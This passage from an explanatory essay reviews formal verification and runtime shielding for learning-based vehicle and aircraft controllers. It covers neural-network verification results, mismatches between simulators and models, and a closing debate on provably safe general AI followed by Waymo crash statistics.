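Both demands are hard to meet on a road. A driver who brakes gently, at 2 m/s², refutes all three models and leaves the set empty. In their 2018 overview, Fulton and Platzer suggest using an unverified model in that case, as a last resort. A driver who speeds up and then notices a parking space also causes a problem, because the car has already discarded the parking model. One could instead use a model in which the driver may brake at any time, but hardly any observation would refute it, so the car would stay cautious indefinitely.

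The 2019 paper partly remedies this by restoring the full set of models when the task changes. In a simulation, a car passed through an intersection with another car in it, then had to avoid a pedestrian who might step onto a crossing. Restoring the set is safe only if the car ends the first task in a state from which it can safely begin the second.

The second demand becomes harder to meet as the set of models grows. Suppose another model describes a car behind that follows so closely that any braking causes a rear-end collision. Once the driver ahead starts to park, no action is safe under both models. But a small set is more likely to lack the accurate model. To help designers build a larger set, Fulton and Platzer wrote programs that change a model and its proof together, for example by adding a disturbance to the motion or making a stationary obstacle move in a circle.

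A car can also choose actions that tell its models apart. In Fulton and Platzer's cruise-control example, the actual relative acceleration is the commanded one multiplied by an unknown factor p. The car learns nothing about p by keeping its relative speed constant, because the commanded acceleration is then zero, but it does learn about p by braking. The active version of their method sometimes requires an action that will refute a model, provided that the action is safe under all the models. If every state offers such an action for every wrong model, the probability that any wrong model remains tends to zero.

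Without that condition, an experiment may use up the only chance to identify the correct model. In one of their counterexamples, a variable x can be set to 1 only at the very start, but to 0 at any time. Under the three models, x either stays constant, grows at the rate 5, or grows at the rate x. If the agent begins with x = 0 and x stays at 0, it refutes the second model but can never distinguish the other two, because both predict that x stays at 0 and the agent can no longer set x to 1.

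In the cruise-control test, p took a new random value in each of 1,000 training episodes of up to 100 steps. Model update learning had no crashes, compared with 204 for justified speculative control, and earned more reward. This is better evidence of usefulness than the 2018 experiment, though the simulation was still simple and one of the models was always right.

### Learning the limits while driving

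A finite set of models is a poor fit for a quantity such as braking strength, which can take any value. Sensor noise is also a problem, because one bad reading could rule out the accurate model. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), by Feng, Zhu and colleagues including Platzer, replaces the set with a single model that contains unknown quantities. Its shield, a program that overrides unsafe actions as in VeriPhy, allows more actions as the agent learns about its surroundings.

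One of their examples is a train that has to stop before a given point. If the driver commands an acceleration u, the train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown but constant. The shield keeps a lower bound θ₁ for θ and an upper bound φ₂ for φ. Full braking, u = −B, then slows the train at a rate of at least

θ₁B − φ₂

If B is 5 m/s² and the shield's only bounds are that θ is at least 0.6 and φ is at most 0.5, the guaranteed deceleration is 2.5 m/s², and a train at 15 m/s needs up to 45 m to stop. If measurements raise the bound on θ to 0.9 and lower the bound on φ to 0.1, the guaranteed deceleration rises to 4.4 m/s² and the stopping distance falls to at most 25.6 m.

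The designers do the proofs beforehand for all values of the bounds, so only the values themselves have to be computed during the journey. They prove the usual conditions for a loop invariant, assuming the bounds are correct. They also prove that a safe action always exists, that tightening a bound never makes a safe state unsafe, and that each rule for computing a bound from measurements is sound.

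The numbers come from noisy measurements, so a bound can be wrong. For example, the error in a measured acceleration might follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². To keep the probability of a wrong bound to at most one in ten million, the shield has to add a margin of 2.6 m/s² to a single measurement, or 0.52 m/s² to the average of 25 measurements. Each such calculation uses part of a safety budget, which is the total probability of failure that the designers accept. If the budget is ε, the theorem guarantees that the whole run is safe with a probability of at least 1 − ε.

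The agent can learn when to use the budget and which measurements to combine, but it must decide without seeing their values. Otherwise it could pick the readings that happen to allow faster driving. For the same reason, it cannot reuse a measurement in a later cycle.

Feng and colleagues compared the adaptive shield with a fixed one and with no shield, and averaged three runs of each. The return is the reward that the trained agent collected per episode:

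| Task | Training crashes, no shield | Return, no shield | Return, fixed shield | Return, adaptive shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train carrying goods over a hill | 111 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Train on irregular tracks, precise sensor | 103 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Train on smoother tracks, noisy sensor | 94 | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 326 | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 987 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

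With either shield, no agent crashed during training or testing. The fixed shield made the agents much less effective, but the adaptive one recovered at least half of the lost effectiveness in every task and nearly all of it in the aircraft task. The aircraft task also resembles Platzer's example of the driver ahead. The intruder aircraft either follows the rules of ACAS X or may do anything, and the agent learned to work out which, so it could avoid violent manoeuvres when the intruder was cooperating.

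The simulations met the shield's assumptions by design, so the absence of crashes confirms the theorem and the software, but not the models. If a real train's brakes weakened during the journey, the assumption that θ is constant would be false.

Running the shield took less than 15% of the training time. The four designs required 32 proofs. KeYmaera X could do 27 with little or no help, and an experienced user could do each of the other five in under an hour. When the shield replaced an unsafe action, the learning algorithm recorded the agent's proposed action with the outcome of the safe one. This training doesn't discourage the agent from proposing unsafe actions, so the agent probably still needs the shield afterward.

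## What is proved when a neural network drives

A shield has to run for as long as the machine does, and it needs a safe action to fall back on. The alternative is to prove before deployment that a trained network never chooses an unsafe action. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) introduced a method for this called VerSAILLE.

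### Checking a network in advance

VerSAILLE starts from a finished dL proof, with its loop invariant and controller monitor. For the car approaching an obstacle, the invariant is v² ≤ 2Bd, and the monitor allows the car to brake at any time but to accelerate only if condition C holds. The designers then have to establish one statement about the network:

for all d and v, if the invariant holds, the network's output passes the controller monitor

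If this is true, the network only makes decisions that the proved controller could have made. The safety proof then covers a car driven by the network, for trips of any length. States outside the invariant don't matter. With the numbers used earlier, a car 20 m from the obstacle at 15 m/s is in such a state, because it will crash whatever the network does. At 30 m it can still stop but must not accelerate, so a network that accelerates there fails the check.

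In practice, a program searches for a counterexample, a state in which the invariant holds but the network's output fails the monitor. Such programs existed before 2024, but they accepted only linear conditions, and v² is not linear. Teuber and colleagues therefore wrote a tool called NCubeV, which works in three steps:

1. It encloses each curve between straight lines. For speeds from 10 to 20 m/s, for example, v² lies between 30v − 225 and 30v − 200.
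2. It divides the possible inputs into regions and passes each region, with its linear conditions, to an existing network checker.
3. It tests the counterexamples that come back against the original curve, because the straight lines can cause false alarms.

For instance, a car at 10 m/s needs 10 m to stop, but the lower line gives only 7.5 m. At a distance of 8 m, the car would therefore seem to satisfy the invariant even though it could not stop in time.

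The third step is practical because these networks consist of ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Within a small enough region of inputs, the same units stay active, so the network reduces to one linear formula. The exact test then involves only the network's few inputs, not its hundreds of units. As a result, NCubeV finds a counterexample whenever one exists within the chosen input ranges.

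The researchers tried the method on networks that other groups had trained to give vertical advisories like those of ACAS X, and they reused the safe regions from the earlier aircraft proofs. There is one network for each previous advisory, and each has 270 ReLUs. When the intruder flew level, two of the eight networks were safe, though the analysis excluded "clear of conflict" messages. The other six had between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of unsafe behaviour. In one case, a network reversed an earlier advisory to climb, and the aircraft came too close six seconds later. When the intruder could also climb or descend, even the two networks that were safe in level flight had counterexamples.

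These were the largest networks the researchers had verified, and in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the number of units. Some tools handle networks with hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, but they check only small regions around particular inputs.

The link between the two proofs was another weakness. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* that KeYmaera X checked one proof and NCubeV the other, but people combined them with pen and paper. Their tool, Vehicle, translates a single statement about the network for both a network checker and a general-purpose prover.

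In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) used Vehicle to verify a network that sets doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration gets too high. They proved that the concentration never exceeds the safe limit, however many doses the network gives. The proof simplifies the patient's body to a single compartment that clears the drug at a rate proportional to its concentration.

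### A network on the highway

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) addresses a test problem set by the ABZ conference on formal methods. A neural network drives a car on a simulated highway and has to avoid the other cars. The study covers a single lane.

In the model, the car ahead may change its acceleration at any moment and brake as hard as B. The network's car reacts at least every T seconds, and its own brakes may be weaker, with a guaranteed deceleration of only b. If the network's car travels at speed v, the car ahead at speed w, and the gap between them is g, braking still prevents a collision if

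g > v²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s and B is 5 m/s². If b is also 5 m/s², any gap is enough, provided the second car is already braking. If b is 3 m/s², the gap has to be more than 41.7 m. The full conditions also allow for reaction time, and KeYmaera X proved that a car whose controller obeys them never collides.

The researchers trained a network that receives the cars' positions and speeds and chooses between braking, keeping its speed and accelerating. NCubeV took 3.6 hours to check the network and found 14,917 regions of unsafe behaviour. Simulations started from these regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, all of which braking would have prevented, and 3,593 crashes when the car ahead made an emergency stop.

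They also ran the network 1,000 times from starting states in which a crash was avoidable. When the car ahead braked hard, the network crashed in 996 of the runs. It never crashed with either of two runtime safeguards, one modelled on VeriPhy and the other on justified speculative control. Each safeguard raised the average reward in these runs from 5.4 to 16.5, close to the 17.6 that the unprotected network earned in ordinary traffic.

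The network drove so badly because the cars in front of it had hardly ever braked during training. The simulator moves the other cars according to the Intelligent Driver Model, a model developed to study traffic jams, in which cars rarely make emergency stops. The simulator also always gave the network's own car full braking power, although the specification allows for weaker brakes.

For a second network, the researchers changed the training. Other cars now started an emergency stop with a probability of 15% in each control cycle, and 80% of the starting states satisfied the invariant. They also made the network smaller, with two layers of 16 units, and assumed full braking power. This network had no crashes in 1,000 runs behind a hard-braking car, but NCubeV still found 11,059 unsafe regions in 1.9 hours:

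| Network | Crashes in 1,000 test runs, hard braking ahead | Unsafe regions | Crashes started from them, ordinary traffic | Crashes started from them, hard braking ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 996 | 14,917 | 538 | 3,593 |
| Retrained | 0 | 11,059 | 4,852 | 8,713 |

The test runs are consistent with the verification results. The runs start from randomly drawn states, and 1,000 runs without a crash are still compatible with a crash rate of about 0.3%. NCubeV looks for failures everywhere, including in states a car would rarely reach. The number of regions is therefore a poor guide to how often a network would crash. These numbers also can't be used to compare the two networks, because the second check covered up to five cars and assumed stronger brakes.

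### Where the model and the simulator disagreed

Prebet and colleagues could not use the networks that came with the test problem, because their "brake" command did not always slow the car down, although the specification says it does. In the simulator's configuration, the command lowered a target speed by 5 m/s, and a separate controller then adjusted the car's speed towards that target. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would therefore accelerate towards the new target of 15 m/s. The researchers switched to a configuration with direct braking and trained their own networks.

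The second network revealed a subtler error, caused by the simulator's time step. In 181 of the crashes in ordinary traffic and 40 of those with hard braking ahead, the car also crashed when it made an emergency stop, which should be safe according to the proof. Suppose a simulator calculates ten steps per second and moves the car throughout each step at the speed it had at the start of the step. A car braking at 5 m/s² from 15 m/s then needs 23.25 m to stop instead of 22.5 m. At 100 steps per second, it needs 22.58 m. With finer steps, the crashes under braking disappeared, but almost all of those caused by the network remained.

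The researchers attribute these faults to the simulator because the specification supports their model. They add that the model is not always right, and that other projects may have no specification to settle the question.

The disagreement also affected justified speculative control, which normally restricts the network only while the model monitor passes. In early experiments, the simulated motion departed from the model so often that the monitor would have switched the restriction off in most states, so the researchers replaced it with a looser check that tests only whether the current state satisfies the invariant. Even then, they had to widen the permitted range of speeds because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside it.

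The hope in Creighton's article is that a car will detect a wrong model and quickly change to the right one. The original monitor did detect that its model was wrong, but it could not tell a harmless rounding error from a dangerous mistake about the brakes, and it would have responded by removing the protection. People had to find the causes, decide which ones mattered and rewrite the check. The new check is looser and gives less warning than the original.

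Prebet and colleagues write that the safeguards provably avoid the crashes, but this is true only when the motion fits the model. In their simulator it often didn't, which weakens the guarantee too. The absence of crashes in 1,000 protected runs is therefore good experimental evidence, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

### Proof and monitoring in Autoware

Autoware is open-source driving software used in research and on real vehicles. It has separate parts for perceiving the surroundings, planning a route and controlling the vehicle. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) examines the controller that steers the vehicle along waypoints supplied by the planner. This controller uses conventional formulas, not a neural network.

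Those formulas are too complicated for KeYmaera X to handle easily, so Ishii proved two properties of a simpler model, adapted from earlier work by Platzer's group. The model allows any steering and acceleration that satisfy certain conditions. The first property is that the vehicle stays within a narrow band around the arc to the next waypoint, and is moving at a suitable speed if it reaches the waypoint. The second is that, as long as the vehicle is moving towards the waypoint, some sequence of control actions gets it there.

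There is no proof that Autoware's code satisfies the model's conditions. Ishii checked afterwards whether it did, using recordings of simulated drives through Tokyo's Shinjuku district, divided into about 2,700 stretches in a simple simulator and 2,000 in a more realistic one. With tolerances of 0.2 m and 0.8 m/s, the vehicle met all the conditions and reached the waypoint in 84% of the stretches in the simple simulator and 77% in the realistic one. Whenever it met the conditions, it reached the waypoint. In most of the other stretches, it either did not satisfy the starting condition or broke a later one and missed the waypoint.

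So the proof applied to roughly four-fifths of the simulated driving, and the only way to tell which parts was to check the recordings. Ishii leaves collision avoidance and a monitor that would intervene during the drive to future work. The study is a useful measure of how far the method has come with software of realistic size, but it verifies only that a vehicle follows a path, not that the path is safe.

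### Perception, models and requirements

Nathan Fulton, who developed justified speculative control with Platzer, has described the main weaknesses of this approach. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2019) lists three assumptions that fail on real machines: that the system already knows where the relevant objects are, that the designers know what every other driver might do, and that their equations predict the motion accurately enough.

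The first objection concerns perception. A proof about stopping at a stop sign treats the sign's position as a number, but a real car has to find the sign in a camera image. The highway network avoided this problem because the simulator supplied the positions and speeds.

Hunt, Fulton and others offer a reply in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They train an object detector first and assume that its position estimates are off by at most a known distance. The safety proof includes this error as a margin, so if the error is at most 1 m, for example, the car treats every obstacle as 1 m closer than it appears. The learning agent still receives the whole image, so it can pursue rewards that the safety model doesn't include. In four simple simulated tasks, an ordinary learning algorithm had between 3,733 and 13,983 safety violations during training. With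 the proved constraints it had none, and it earned about as much reward or more.

A margin can compensate for a slightly inaccurate detector, but not for one that misses a pedestrian altogether, which breaks the assumption. Fulton and colleagues suggest proving properties of the vision system itself, such as that objects don't vanish from one moment to the next, but they acknowledge that correct vision is hard to define in general. This seems to be the most serious objection for self-driving cars, because the difficult part of the problem is now assumed rather than proved.

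Someone also has to write the model. In the highway study, the traffic model was built on the assumption that each additional car ahead was faster than the one behind it. Real traffic jams constantly violate this assumption. Fulton and colleagues propose that a machine learn the effects of its actions and then construct new, proved constraints. In their exploratory experiments, constraints built this way worked much better than ones based on the designers' original assumptions.

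The requirement may be incomplete even if the model is right. In the vancomycin study, a controller that never gave a dose would satisfy the proved requirement but leave the patient's infection untreated. Sirman and colleagues rely on training to make the doses effective. Platzer recommends this division between proved safety and learned effectiveness, but it works only if the designers include every serious harm in the safety requirement.

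### The dispute over general-purpose AI

Some people want proofs for AI systems of every kind, including ones far more capable than people, and not just for machines that move. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, argues in his talk *Provably Safe AI* that artificial general intelligence without at least quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell a medicine without them. As evidence that proofs are possible, he describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated method extracted the algorithm as a Python program, and his group then proved that the program adds any numbers correctly. Steve Omohundro, who wrote a paper on provably safe systems with Tegmark, discussed the idea in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Steve Omohundro on Provably Safe AGI* (2023), which also covered software that carries its own proof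 and tamper-proof hardware.

Andrew Dickson disputes this in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argues that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, nobody could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions to derive strong guarantees. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, where he says that one kind of proposal would need roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He supports using AI to write verified software, but doesn't think this can replace work on AI safety. He also thinks that people who built only such software would lose out to those building generally capable AI.

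AI is making proofs much easier to produce, as GPT-5's proofs in KeYmaera X illustrate, but Dickson's objection is about the model of the world, which a better prover doesn't supply. Tegmark's example avoids the problem because addition has an exact definition. "The car never hits the obstacle" also has one, once someone has measured the distance. Nobody has a comparable formula for "this assistant never helps anyone cause serious harm", so the results for cars and aircraft offer little support for extending the method to claims like that.

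Tegmark's legal proposal is easier to defend than the idea of a complete proof, because a quantitative bound can also come from experience. Clinical trials provide such bounds for medicines, and driverless cars now have a comparable record.

### Crash rates on real roads

Creighton's article says that the next generation of cyber-physical systems could reduce crashes by 90%, if people implement them correctly, but gives no source. The largest body of evidence comes from the robotaxi company Waymo, which published figures in September 2026 for 270 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of June. Compared with human drivers in the same five metropolitan areas, it reports:

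| Type of crash | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% |
| Serious injury or worse | 95% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 86% |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 82% |

The 90% figure therefore lies between Waymo's results for all injury crashes and for serious ones. The company counts 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies about 185 instead of about 1,025. The figures include crashes that were another driver's fault. They do not test the article's claim for every kind of crash or for traffic worldwide.

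The numbers are Waymo's own. But according to Quartz (2026), the underlying research, done partly with the reinsurer Swiss Re, was peer reviewed, and Waymo reports its crashes to federal safety authorities. Quartz also notes analysts' reservations, including that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance.

This evidence comes from miles driven, not from proofs. Waymo mentions a "formal safety review" before deployment, but "formal" here means an official procedure with acceptance criteria. In 2019, Fulton and colleagues warned that fully autonomous systems might never reach the road if driving were the only way to establish their safety. That warning was too pessimistic, but their other argument against relying on statistics still applies. Even a small change to the software can invalidate the earlier version's safety record, and a company that had to start again after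 every change would need hundreds of millions of new miles each time.
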